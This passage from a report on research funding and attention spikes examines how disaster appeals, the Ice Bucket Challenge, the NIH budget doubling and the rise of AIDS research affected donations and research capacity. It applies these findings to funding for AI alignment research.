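The aid charities gained donations and did not lose them later. Other charities also gained at first but lost about as much in the following weeks, so the appeals changed when they received donations but not how much they received in total. Total giving over the 20 weeks was almost 7 percent higher. Health charities did worst, with donations about 5 percent below normal over the whole period. A cancer charity that looked only at the first month would have seen its income rise and missed the later fall.

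Scharf and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving. An appeal makes each pound given to the appeal charity more satisfying. This increases total giving, and it also increases the appeal charity's share of the total. Let γ measure how strongly the demand for warm glow responds to its price, and σ how readily donors accept the satisfaction of one gift in place of another. In the one-period version of the model, other charities lose money only if

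σ > |γ|.

If σ is above 1 but below this value, donors treat the two kinds of giving as substitutes, but both charities still receive more because total giving has grown. A simultaneous rise in donations across a sector is therefore poor evidence that its charities are not competing. The competition may become visible only when giving falls back.

The 2017 paper and a 2022 interview with Smith differ somewhat on why other charities gained at all. The paper rejects the idea that appeals simply make all giving more salient, because only people who gave to disaster relief also gave more to other charities. In the interview, the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question*, Smith favours that explanation and suggests that thinking about disaster relief reminds people of other causes. Both could be right if the reminder works mainly on people whom the appeal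 has already moved to give.

Donations seem to have responded less to the disaster than to the request for money. They did not rise detectably on the date of the disaster or in the two weeks before the appeal. The committee has a standing arrangement with broadcasters, banks and telephone companies that lets it collect money as soon as it launches an appeal. This fits Kingdon's account, in which those who have prepared benefit when attention arrives. The committee's role also means that the 71 percent is the combined effect of news and organised fundraising.

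The account holders are unusually generous. Just over half are in the top tenth of British donors, and the median holder gives £450 a year. They cannot take money back out of the account, so everything in it will eventually go to charity, and some of the apparent increase could be donations they would otherwise have made later. Scharf and colleagues found no later dip when they extended the period beyond 20 weeks, which counts against a large shift in timing, but a small reduction spread over several years would be very hard to detect.

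#### Giving after deadly tornadoes

American tax records cover a full year and a much larger share of donations. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) combined these records with the paths of 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. They looked at areas in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, where residents had not suffered damage themselves. They tested whether these residents claimed more charitable deductions in years when tornadoes killed more people. The timing of a tornado is close to random, so other changes in giving should mostly average out.

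Deryugina and Marx found that each additional tornado death was associated with about $2.2 million more in donations. The standard error was $1.1 million, so the effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was a little over $1 million. The estimate for charities within 20 miles of the tornado, about $740,000 more per death, is even less certain. They found no loss among charities in the areas where the extra donors lived, and in the earlier version they could rule out losses there of more than 16 percent of the new giving.

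Because the figures are annual, short-term time shifting is less of a concern. Most deadly tornadoes strike in spring, so a gift brought forward from autumn would not change the year's total. The figures leave out donors who don't itemise their deductions, but itemised gifts make up about 84 percent of individual giving. Deryugina and Marx also could not tell whether donors gave less to charities in other states. Even so, total giving rose, so the supply of donations is not fixed.

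This study examines how disasters affect giving rather than how publicity does, but one finding hints at a role for the news. Tornadoes in another state generally had no detectable effect on giving, even when they were no farther away than in-state ones. Deryugina and Marx suggest that local media coverage may explain this, or that people feel closer to others in their own state.

#### Losses outside the charity sector

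When people give more to charity, most of the extra money may come from household spending or savings, but some may come from political donations. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found that in the six weeks after foreign natural disasters, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent while political donations fell by 18.8 percent. These percentages have different bases, so they don't show how many dollars moved from one to the other. The finding still suggests that a study of charities alone can overstate how much of the giving is additional.

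Laboratory experiments are less encouraging than the field studies. Deryugina and Marx cite many in which an opportunity to give to one charity reduced gifts to others. But participants usually divide a small sum the experimenter gives them, which makes a trade-off almost unavoidable. The evidence from disasters should carry more weight. It suggests a real increase in giving over periods of five months to a year, with losses for some causes.

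### How many emergency donors give again

New gifts can be additional and still leave a charity no better off two years later. A philanthropy researcher writing for Generocity (2021) reports that disaster donations usually slow to a trickle by the fifth or sixth month, even though needs continue. Whether a spike leads to steady income depends on how many of the new donors return.

American Jewish World Service, a New York charity, is one of the better cases. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cultivating Loyalty After a Disaster*, 35,657 people gave to it for the first time after the tsunami, and nearly 26 percent of them later gave again. The charity had only about 4,890 donors in the year before the disaster, so the 9,000 or so who returned were nearly twice that number. Even a low rate of return can make a large and lasting difference to a small organisation.

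Larger charities report worse figures. Blackbaud's *The American Red Cross Reinvigorates Direct Mail and Uncovers New Donor Intelligence* reports that 5 percent of the Red Cross's disaster donors gave again. This is a rough indication at best, because the document is marketing material from a company that sells fundraising software and its dates are inconsistent. It counts donors who joined up to 2013 but measures whether they gave again before an earthquake in 2011.

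How people give affects whether a charity can ask them again. After the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, the Red Cross raised $26 million by text message in little more than a week, but only about 5 percent of those donors agreed to let it contact them, according to the fundraising blog Queer Ideas' *What should you do with newly recruited Haiti emergency donors?*. The same post reports that at the IRC, another aid charity, emergency donors were 85 percent more likely than other recruits to answer their first follow-up appeal. That appeal told them what their gift had done, though the post says other conditions also differed.

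Some donors stay for a while before they leave. A fundraiser interviewed in NonProfit PRO's *Fundraising Lessons Learned From Haiti* says some organisations typically keep such "episodic" donors for two to three years. *Cultivating Disaster Donors Using Data Analytics*, a study of 8.6 million Red Cross mailings from 2009 to 2011, notes that donors who have become regular contributors bring in much more money than new ones, but they lapse over time, so the charity has to keep replacing them.

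None of these figures is properly compared with the return rate of donors who join in ordinary months. A return rate of 26 percent would be disappointing if half of those donors gave again, and impressive if a tenth did. Charities with high return rates may also be more likely to publish them. It seems safe to conclude that most emergency donors do not return, but the figures don't show whether they are worth less than other new donors.

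#### The cost of asking and being refused

A German study suggests that an appeal can also affect people who ignore it. In *Dynamic Charitable Giving*, Grunewald, Oslislo and colleagues (2026) followed more than 127,000 regular donors to an international charity from 2018 to 2023. The charity sent 35 letters asking donors to raise their monthly payments and 17 asking for a single extra gift, often for an emergency. Because of administrative limits, donors received the same letter at different times, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

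A request to pay more raised the average monthly payment by €0.19, from a base of about €16. The increase was 32 percent smaller if the donor had received a one-off appeal in the previous 30 to 120 days. Compared with donors who had received no one-off appeal, those who gave to it later raised their monthly payments by nearly four times as much, while those who declined it raised theirs by less than half as much. Enough people declined to bring the average down. The effect of declining largely disappeared after about 90 days, but the positive effect of giving lasted throughout the period studied.

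Grunewald and colleagues conclude that giving strengthens a person's inclination to give and refusing weakens it. Donors who gave responded more to the next letter, whereas they should have responded less if they had merely run out of money. This explanation is less certain than the 32 percent figure, because donors chose whether to answer the first appeal. The two groups had similar giving histories before the letter arrived, but they may have differed in ways the records don't show, such as a growing interest in the charity's work.

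These donors had supported the charity for years, and the trigger was a letter rather than a news story. Still, the results give a charity a reason not to ask everyone for a long-term commitment when alarm is at its height. It could first ask those who have just given, then ask the others some months later.

### The Ice Bucket Challenge

The disaster studies track donations only until the charity receives them. A relief agency can spend a donation on tents and clean water within days, whereas a research funder has to find good proposals and people able to carry them out. The donors may also differ. Someone who sees a flooded town knows roughly what a gift will buy, but a gift to research pays for work that may take ten years or fail. A few large foundations supply much of the money for alignment research, so the behaviour of people giving £25 online is an especially uncertain guide to how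 that funding responds to news coverage.

The ALS Ice Bucket Challenge is a rare case of a viral spike in attention that paid for research on a large scale. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a usually fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In the summer of 2014, millions of people filmed themselves tipping iced water over their heads and challenged friends to do the same or donate to fight the disease. Between 29 July and 29 August, the ALS Association, an American charity, received $100.9 million, up from $2.8 million in the same weeks of 2013. More than three million people gave, averaging a little over $30 each. The association raised $115 million over the summer, and ALS charities worldwide raised about $220 million.

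Some critics thought much of this money would otherwise have gone to other charities, as the philosopher William MacAskill argued at the time. Deryugina and Marx list a laboratory experiment on the campaign, by Harwell, Zindler and Eckel, among the studies that found such losses. Scharf and colleagues, who cite MacAskill, call the general concern exaggerated, but their evidence comes from disaster appeals and telethons. Nobody tracked what the three million people who took part in the challenge gave to other charities.

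The surge in donations did not recur. The association tried to make the challenge an annual event, but the August 2015 campaign raised only a small fraction of the first summer's total.

#### From donations to laboratories

The association, however, set aside $77 million, about two thirds of the money, for research and committed it over several years. Most of the rest went to patient services and education. The association later commissioned RTI International, a non-profit research institute, to evaluate the results. In its 2019 evaluation, RTI found that the association's annual research spending had risen by 187 percent. RTI also examined the researchers who had received the money and the further grants they won.

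The association spread the money out, so a few weeks of donations paid for several years of larger research budgets. This gave laboratories time to hire people and finish projects, which they could not have done if the association had spent the whole sum in 2015. But a one-off sum eventually runs out, so the researchers' later grants matter more for lasting growth. If a young scientist uses a first grant from the association to win government funding, the work can continue after the original money is gone.

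The evaluation cannot show how often that happened because of the challenge, since it has no control group. The organisation that commissioned it had also raised and spent the money. The association chose the scientists it thought most promising, and some of them would have won other grants without its help. A better test would compare the funded scientists with applicants who narrowly missed out. US government funding for ALS research also grew in the following years, but so did the overall budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Comparing ALS with a similar disease that had no viral campaign, such as Huntington's, would help separate the campaign's effect from that of the larger NIH budget.

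#### The genes and the drug

The best-known scientific result of the Ice Bucket Challenge is the link between ALS and the gene NEK1, which an international team of more than 80 researchers reported in 2016. Harmful variants of the gene appear in about 3 percent of cases. The ALS Association had put $1 million of the challenge money into Project MinE, one of the sequencing efforts behind the discovery. It counts NEK1 among five ALS genes that researchers found in the years after the campaign. Project MinE began in 2013, before the challenge, and the cost of sequencing DNA was falling quickly. The money probably sped up the discovery, but other funders might have paid for the same work a year or two later.

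The drug AMX0035 shows how much an assessment of the Ice Bucket Challenge can depend on when it is made. The ALS Association gave about $2.2 million towards the drug's development and first trial, in which 137 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 24 weeks. Patients on the drug declined more slowly, and US regulators approved it in September 2022 under the name Relyvrio. Supporters of the challenge could then cite an approved treatment that its donations had helped fund. A larger trial, with 664 patients over 48 weeks, later found no benefit. Amylyx, the drug's maker, announced the result in March 2024 and said the following month that it would take the drug off the market.

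The drug's failure does not mean the money was wasted. Most experimental drugs fail, and a field has useful research capacity if it can run two controlled trials of a candidate and abandon it when the larger one is negative. But an evaluation in 2022 would have counted the drug as a major achievement of the campaign, and one in 2024 would not. A steadier measure would be the number of scientists who entered ALS research because of the challenge and were still working on the disease a decade later, but RTI's 2019 evaluation came too early to provide it.

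## Statistical studies of how researchers respond to new money

A larger budget for ALS research adds capacity only if it brings in scientists who would otherwise have worked on something else, or keeps some who would have left. Economists have tried to measure these moves by following researchers before and after a funder offers money for a chosen topic. Most of their evidence comes from American medical and energy research, where public agencies keep good records of their grants.

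### The price of changing direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to make a scientist change topic. The NIH awards grants through two main channels, one of which is open to almost any project scientists want to propose. In the other, the NIH sets money aside for a subject it has chosen and publishes a request for applications. Myers measured how similar each request was to scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied.

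According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on a scientist's chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Larger sums also drew more applicants, but had much less effect than similarity.

Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version of the model:

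Pr(apply) = α + βS + γF + δn.

S is the similarity between the request and the scientist's past work, F is the money on offer, and n is the number of rivals the scientist expects. The equation includes n because a large sum attracts many applicants, which deters others. Myers first predicts every scientist's chance of applying from S and F alone, adds up the rivals' chances to get n, and then estimates the full equation. Leaving out n makes scientists appear much less responsive to money than they are. If a request is less similar to a scientist's work by ΔS, the funder must offer (β/γ)ΔS more money to keep the chance of an application the same.

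According to the abstract of a 2018 draft by Myers, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a change of this size "a qualitatively small difference". These figures imply initial funding of about $330,000 a year per scientist, so a funder with $20 million a year could support 60 scientists who choose their own topics, or 15 who each move by one standard deviation.

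The published paper describes the cost in terms of expected funding, which is the size of an award multiplied by the chance of winning it. A funder can therefore produce a fourfold increase by doubling both, instead of making awards four times larger. The NIH's requests offered larger awards than the open channel did, and applicants were more likely to win them.

The extra money may not be wasted. Myers found that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones, and that the scientists who pursued them may have been productive enough to more than offset the extra cost. This extra cost also applies only to targeted grants on the scale the NIH was using. Myers found no sign that the NIH's requests favoured "hot" topics, whereas money that follows a burst of publicity probably does, and scientists may accept less money to join a widely discussed field.

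### Whether the money moves them and whether they stay

Accounts differ on how long the change lasts, even for the NIH. Myers says in his slides that redirections persist. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) describes the same study as showing that winners' papers match the request closely at first and less closely after a few years. Both accounts could be right if winners drift only part of the way back. Myers is the better authority on his own results, but it is unclear how much of the change would remain after ten years.

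Mancuso and Broström studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They compared the wording of each call with the later papers of winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but winners did not move measurably more than rejected applicants. The lack of movement was particularly striking among male and junior winners.

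One explanation is that preparing an application gives scientists new ideas and collaborators, whether or not they win. If so, a funding call can redirect more scientists than it pays for, which would suit a small funder. But scientists may also apply because they are already moving towards the topic, in which case the call would be funding a change already under way. Matching applicants with non-applicants cannot rule this out, because scientists' earlier papers don't show their plans to change topic.

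Results from energy research are more favourable to targeted funding. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who held grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation (NSF) with matched controls. After funding, the grant holders' publications became more similar to the grant topic than the controls' did. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, an Energy Department agency that backs high-risk projects and explicitly tries to attract scientists who are new to clean energy. It was smaller for general NSF calls.

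ARPA-E's success may be partly due to the size of its grants as well as how it chooses them. It has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. That is about $2.5 million per project, although not all the recipients are academics. Grant holders' papers should also match the funded topic during a project, because the funder is paying for them. The papers they publish after the funding ends are a better test of whether the field has grown.

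The Sloan Foundation, which funded Popp's research, notes in its project description that an established scientist who moves into clean energy also leaves another subject. Students choosing their first subject don't leave one behind, but a method that relies on earlier publications cannot detect them. Dugoua (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, proposes counting doctoral dissertations on energy technology between 1980 and 2020 instead. Dugoua points out that large economic models often assume a fixed supply of researchers, so in these models subsidies can only move people between clean and dirty technologies. That assumption is reasonable over two years but not over twenty.

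Attention may also draw scientists to a topic without new money. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) compares topics associated with a scientific prize with similar topics without one. The prizewinning topics began to grow unusually fast in the first year after the prize. Where NIH data were available, these topics had received the same funding as the comparison topics or slightly less before the prize, so money doesn't seem to explain the difference. But prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to take off. Prizes also bring prestige among scientists, which a frightening news story may not.

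### The cost of moving far

Scientists who move a long way tend to produce less influential work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied this in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they used the journals that an author cites. If u counts the references to each journal in the author's earlier work and v does the same for a new paper, the size of the pivot is

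1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The pivot is 0 if a new paper cites the same journals as the author's earlier work in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose the earlier work cites three journals 4, 3 and 0 times, and the new paper cites them 0, 3 and 4 times. The cosine similarity between the two sets of counts is 9/25, so the pivot is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64.

Hill and colleagues then looked at how often papers became hits, defined as the 5 percent most cited in their field and year. About 7.4 percent of papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. This penalty appeared across fields and career stages and had grown over five decades. Work that involved a large pivot was also less likely to be published.

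In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers from many fields to study the virus, often far from their usual subjects. COVID-19 papers attracted many citations because so many people needed the results, but among these papers, the ones furthest from their authors' earlier work still did worse. An urgent topic can therefore raise average citations even while many newcomers struggle, so anyone who judges a field's growth by citations may miss the problem.

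The finding is a weaker guide to lasting capacity. The first paper after a move may be poor because the author is still learning, and a funder interested in capacity should care more about later papers. A referee's report on an earlier version, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but says the benefits of pivoting needed more attention. The referee also suggests that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the pattern, and questions measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Citations may also undervalue a newcomer who brings in a useful method that others take years to adopt.

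### When money raises pay instead of output

Money can also fail to expand a field because it goes into higher salaries. Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending is pay. The number of trained scientists changes slowly, so when a government suddenly spends more, employers bid against one another for the existing scientists.

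A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Treat spending as pay multiplied by hours of work, and let ε be the percentage by which hours rise when pay rises by 1 percent. For small changes, the share of new spending that buys extra work is

ε / (1 + ε).

If ε, the elasticity of research supply with respect to pay, is 0.25, a fifth of the new money buys more research and the rest raises pay. If ε is 3, three quarters buys more research. ε is small in fields where training takes a decade and larger in fields that new people can enter quickly, so the same budget can buy much more additional research in some fields than in others.

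Goolsbee used survey data on American scientists' and engineers' pay and found that federal research spending raised their wages significantly, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well such spending works might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies that receive no government money, so they may do less of it.

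Higher pay keeps some scientists from leaving and, over time, attracts students who would have chosen another career. But a short burst of money is likely to end before those students finish training.

### The NIH doubling

Between 1998 and 2003 the NIH budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 76 percent after inflation. A bipartisan coalition in Congress had pressed for the money. Unlike the growth of AIDS research, the doubling was not mainly a response to one new epidemic, so studying it helps separate the effects of a funding surge from those of alarm. The budget then rose by only 3 percent in 2004 and 2.2 percent in 2005, and hardly changed in the next two years. By 2007 its purchasing power was 6.6 percent lower than in 2004.

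In *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) argue that the rapid doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget between 1998 and 2003 was an inefficient way to build a larger research system. Their main reason is that expansion brings adjustment costs, such as hiring staff, buying equipment and disrupting laboratories, which they assume rise faster than the size of the change. For example, if adding x researchers in a year costs x² units, adding 100 at once costs 10,000 units, while adding 20 a year for five years costs 2,000. But the slower route produces 300 person-years of work over the five years instead of 500, which could matter a great deal if the problem is urgent.

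They also use a stock-and-flow model, much like the one given earlier, that shows why young people can suffer even when a field keeps all its growth. An invented field with 1,000 researchers, a tenth of whom leave each year, needs 100 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 researchers in five equal annual steps, it has to take in 200 newcomers in the first year and 240 in the fifth. After that it needs only 150 a year, so students who began training when there were 240 openings compete for far fewer, even though the field has grown by half.

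The NIH's grant records show a similar squeeze. The table uses Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for the agency's standard grants to individual researchers and similar awards.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people without a previous grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previous grant holders | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
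| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

While the budget nearly doubled, awards to first-time holders rose by only 11 percent. Much of the money went into larger grants. The average grant for a new project rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003. By 2006 both groups were submitting far more applications than in 1998 but winning fewer awards. Researchers who feared for their laboratories applied repeatedly, which took time from research and from reviewing other people's proposals.

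Much of the harm fell on postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate. Senior scientists had used the money to hire more of them, many from abroad, while the number of scientists leading their own projects barely changed. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent to do so in the 2000s. Some of this decline began well before 1998, and they don't blame the doubling for the long rise in the age at which scientists win their first grant. But they criticize the NIH for not using its large amount of new money to improve young researchers' prospects.

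There is little evidence that the doubling of the NIH budget raised scientific output. The number of American biomedical papers grew steadily after 1999, with no visible jump. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite Jacob and Lefgren's comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning increased publications only slightly, though more for younger scientists than older ones. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that none of this shows how much research there would have been without the doubling, or whether the papers got better.

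In the decade before the doubling, the NIH budget grew by about 40 percent after inflation. At that pace, it would have been about 45 percent above its 1998 level by 2009. Freeman and Van Reenen reported a forecast that the budget would by then be 13.4 percent below its 2004 peak, which works out to about 52 percent above its 1998 level. On this rough calculation, most of the gain over the old trend would have disappeared within eleven years of the start of the doubling. The 2009 economic stimulus then gave the NIH another large temporary sum.

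Even a short gap in funding can damage a laboratory. *Science, Interrupted*, a study of delays in renewing NIH grants, finds that in the two years around a delay, affected laboratories cut spending by over 20 percent in an average month and by over 90 percent at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees. Laboratories with other grants cut less, so a second funder can protect capacity even if it adds little to total funding. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that universities save part of each grant to support researchers when budgets level off.

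Universities might find it hard to save during a boom. Laird (2020), in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems*, argues that competitive grants for separate projects encourage every university to expand its research, because any of them might win. The number of universities awarding doctorates grew from 89 in 1945 to 425 in 2003. Each expansion created more researchers who needed grants, until they needed more money than Congress would provide. On this view, the doubling failed to relieve the shortage partly because it increased the number of applicants.

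### How far the results carry over to alignment

Some of these findings from biomedicine apply less well to alignment than others, partly because training times differ. Someone who already knows machine learning can start useful alignment work after months of extra training, whereas a biologist may spend more than a decade as a student and postdoc. More of a new alignment budget should therefore pay for extra work, and fewer people will be halfway through training when the money stops. Experienced supervisors still take years to develop, so the shortage of mentors may last much longer than the shortage of juniors.

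Myers's estimate of $1 million a year is a poor guide to the cost of moving a machine learning researcher into alignment, because it is for biomedical scientists applying for grants that support laboratories, equipment and staff. An alignment funder may mainly have to pay one person's salary and computing costs. The change of topic can also be small, because researchers in both fields often use the same models and programming tools. But many of the people the funder wants could earn far more at an AI company, so targeted money may have to compensate them for lost income as well as the effort of changing topic.

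High industry pay also changes how Goolsbee's argument applies to alignment. Federal research spending is large enough to raise the pay of whole professions, but alignment employs a tiny part of the machine learning workforce. If 500 new alignment posts drew on a hypothetical pool of 200,000 qualified engineers, they would increase demand by only 0.25 percent and hardly affect pay. If the same posts required several years of alignment experience and only 300 people had it, employers would mostly hire from one another. A funder that trains newcomers should therefore get more additional research for its money than one that competes for established researchers.

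The pivot penalty probably applies to alignment research too, but less strongly. Moving from training language models to testing them for deception is a smaller change than moving from economics to COVID-19 research, as some economists did in 2020. Alignment is also a young field, so newcomers compete with fewer established specialists. But a philosopher or physicist who joins after reading an alarming article may have a lot to learn, and good supervision probably matters more for them than the size of the grant.

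Methods based on publications work less well for people outside universities. An engineer at an AI company may do alignment research for years and publish little of it, so a comparison like Popp's would show no change of direction. Someone who leaves a non-profit for such a company may continue the same research there, but a count of non-profit staff would show a loss.

The effects of a sudden stop in funding probably apply best to alignment research, because a small number of donors can withdraw faster than Congress did. Many university scientists keep a salary when a grant ends, but an independent alignment researcher may have no other income. Such researchers can often find well-paid work in industry within months, which spares them the years that many biomedical postdocs spent waiting for a permanent post but gives funders less time to replace the grant before the researcher leaves.

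## The history of AIDS research

In June 1981, doctors in Los Angeles reported a rare pneumonia in five previously healthy young gay men. The underlying disease, soon named AIDS, destroys the immune system, and by 1984 scientists had traced it to the virus now called HIV. The NIH recorded no spending on AIDS in the budget year that ended in September 1981. By 1990 it was spending $741 million a year on the disease, nearly a tenth of its budget. American news coverage of AIDS had by then been falling for three years, so decades of records show what happened to the research after the decline began.

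### Coverage, deaths and money

The Kaiser Family Foundation's *AIDS at 21* (2004) tracked AIDS coverage in seven US newspapers and three network news programmes, which together ran more than 41,000 stories between 1981 and 2002. The table shows this coverage alongside annual deaths, rounded from government counts, and NIH spending from the Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991). Spending is by fiscal year, which starts the previous October.

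| Year | News coverage | US deaths from AIDS | NIH spending on AIDS ($ million) | Spending per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | First reports | over 100 | 0 | – |
| 1982 | Rising | 450 | 3.4 | $8,000 |
| 1983 | Rising | 1,500 | 21.7 | $14,000 |
| 1984 | Rising | 3,500 | 44.1 | $13,000 |
| 1985 | Rising; Rock Hudson's illness | 7,000 | 63.7 | $9,000 |
| 1986 | Rising | 12,000 | 134.7 | $11,000 |
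| 1987 | Peak, over 5,000 stories | 16,000 | 260.9 | $16,000 |
| 1988 | Falling | 21,000 | 473.3 | $23,000 |
| 1989 | Falling | 28,000 | 602.3 | $22,000 |
| 1990 | Falling | 31,000 | 740.5 | $24,000 |
| 1991 | Small rise; Magic Johnson | 37,000 | 804.6 | $22,000 |

Deaths grew faster than spending at first, so spending per death fell between 1983 and 1985. It then grew by a factor of two and a half over the next three years. After 1988, deaths and spending grew at about the same pace.

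Media coverage of AIDS began to fall about six years before the number of new cases did. Annual deaths reached roughly 50,000 in 1995 and fell by more than half within two years, after doctors began prescribing several drugs together. In 2002 the outlets in the Kaiser study ran fewer than 1,000 stories about AIDS. The share of Americans who named AIDS as the country's most urgent health problem fell from 68 percent in 1987 to 17 percent in 2002.

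Research funding did not fall when media coverage did. The Congressional Research Service (1998) put NIH spending on AIDS at $1.61 billion for 1998, and the NIH Office of AIDS Research gives $3.294 billion for 2024. Adjusted for consumer prices, the 2024 figure is about 85 percent higher than the 1990 figure, though research costs have risen faster.

### A slow start

The NIH lost more than 11 percent of its purchasing power in 1981 and 1982, so its first AIDS money came out of other research. Congress first added money in July 1983, providing about $9 million of that year's $21.7 million in AIDS funding. Nearly half of the 1982 AIDS spending went to the NIH's own laboratories, which could change direction without applying for a grant. Most outside scientists had to wait, although the NIH's infectious disease institute added money to some existing grants before the end of 1981. The NIH's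 National Cancer Institute began preparing a call for proposals after a conference in September 1981, published it in August 1982 and made the first awards in March 1983. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the NIH's habit of waiting for good proposals was too slow for AIDS.

The work would have gone more slowly still without an earlier burst of public concern. In the 1970s the "War on Cancer" had paid for a large programme on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. When scientists began to suspect that a retrovirus caused AIDS, those laboratories quickly switched to studying it. A technique for screening cancer drugs also led to AZT, the first AIDS drug, which US regulators approved in March 1987. Expertise built during one spike in attention can therefore help during a later one, even for a different disease.

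### What the money followed

The film star Rock Hudson disclosed in July 1985 that he had AIDS, and he died on 2 October, the day after fiscal year 1986 began. NIH spending on AIDS more than doubled that fiscal year, and Congress began to reserve set sums for AIDS in the institutes' regular budgets. Hudson's fame may have made it easier for politicians to vote for this money, but he was the subject of only 7 percent of AIDS stories in 1985, while 15 percent were about the safety of donated blood. The epidemic would soon have required the money anyway, because deaths were nearly doubling each year and a new blood test was showing how many apparently healthy people carried the virus.

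Spending on medical care offers a rough control because it rises with the number of sick people, regardless of press coverage. According to Steckel's *Federal expenditures for HIV research, education, prevention, medical care, and cash assistance*, the federal government spent almost the same on AIDS research as on AIDS care from 1985 to 1987, with $344 million for research and $325 million for care in 1987. In 1988, research spending rose by 92 percent and care spending by 44 percent. Care spending then caught up and was slightly higher by 1990. The 1988 budget, which Congress settled in 1987, the year coverage peaked, is therefore the best evidence that research funding grew by more than the growth in illness would predict.

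ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, also began in 1987. Its members blocked traffic on Wall Street that March to demand faster access to drugs, and later occupied government buildings. The group formed too late to explain the increases of 1986 and 1987, when NIH spending on AIDS roughly doubled each year. It was founded as news coverage peaked, so budget totals cannot show how much the group and the coverage each contributed to the 1988 increase.

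Scientists had pressed for money before ACT UP existed. The Scientist's *AIDS Funding Outlook Hazy* reports that a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine urged a massive increase in funding in late 1986, after a six-month study, and criticised the NIH for enlisting too few university researchers. Pendlebury's *AIDS In The USA* reports that an immunochemist called in the spring of 1987 for tripling the federal AIDS research budget, which was then nearly half a billion dollars. Congress therefore had a costed proposal from a respected body when public alarm was greatest, the combination that Kingdon's theory requires.

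By contrast, funding grew slowly after the basketball player Magic Johnson announced in November 1991 that he had HIV. He accounted for 12 percent of AIDS stories that year and 16 percent the next, a larger share than Hudson ever had. The Congressional Research Service's *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs* shows that HIV funding across the health department, which includes the NIH, rose by only 4 percent in 1992 and 6 percent in 1993.

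The NIH's AIDS funding rose by $240 million, or 30 percent, in 1992, after Magic Johnson announced that he had HIV. Much of that increase was probably existing work, because three institutes for mental health and addiction research joined the NIH that year and brought their AIDS projects with them. HIV funding across the whole Department of Health and Human Services rose by only $72 million. The department's next large increase, of 24 percent, came in 1994, in a new president's first budget and without comparable publicity.

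Coverage and organised pressure thus explain the growth of 1986 to 1988 better than deaths alone do. Johnson was very famous, but his announcement had little visible effect on the field's budget, which was already large by then.

### Why the growth lasted

Early AIDS funding mostly added to total research funding. Officials and congressional staff told an Institute of Medicine committee that Congress considered the AIDS budget separately from at least 1985 to 1989, and the committee saw little reason to think the money would otherwise have gone to other diseases. But the White House budget office capped the NIH's total headcount, so in 1986 only 9 of the agency's 235 AIDS posts were new, and the rest were moved from other work.

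Some of the money paid for organisations that outlived individual projects. From 1986 the NIH funded networks of hospitals, laboratories and statisticians that could run one drug trial after another. The best known, the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, showed in 1994 that giving AZT to pregnant women and their newborns cut mother-to-child transmission by about two thirds. A hospital in such a network can keep trained nurses and data managers between trials, whereas a hospital with a grant for one trial may have to dismiss them when the trial ends. The networks now receive funding in seven-year cycles, much longer than most scientists' grants.

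#### An office and a share of the budget

AIDS research also gained a central office in 1988, the NIH Office of AIDS Research. The office's *OAR History* explains that no single institute could cover the disease because it attacks many organs and affects people of all ages. A 1993 law made the office responsible for planning, coordinating, evaluating and funding AIDS research throughout the NIH. Congress gave it the whole AIDS budget directly only for 1995. In other years the institutes received the money, but the office helped decide how much each would get and, with the NIH director, could move up to 3 percent of it between them.

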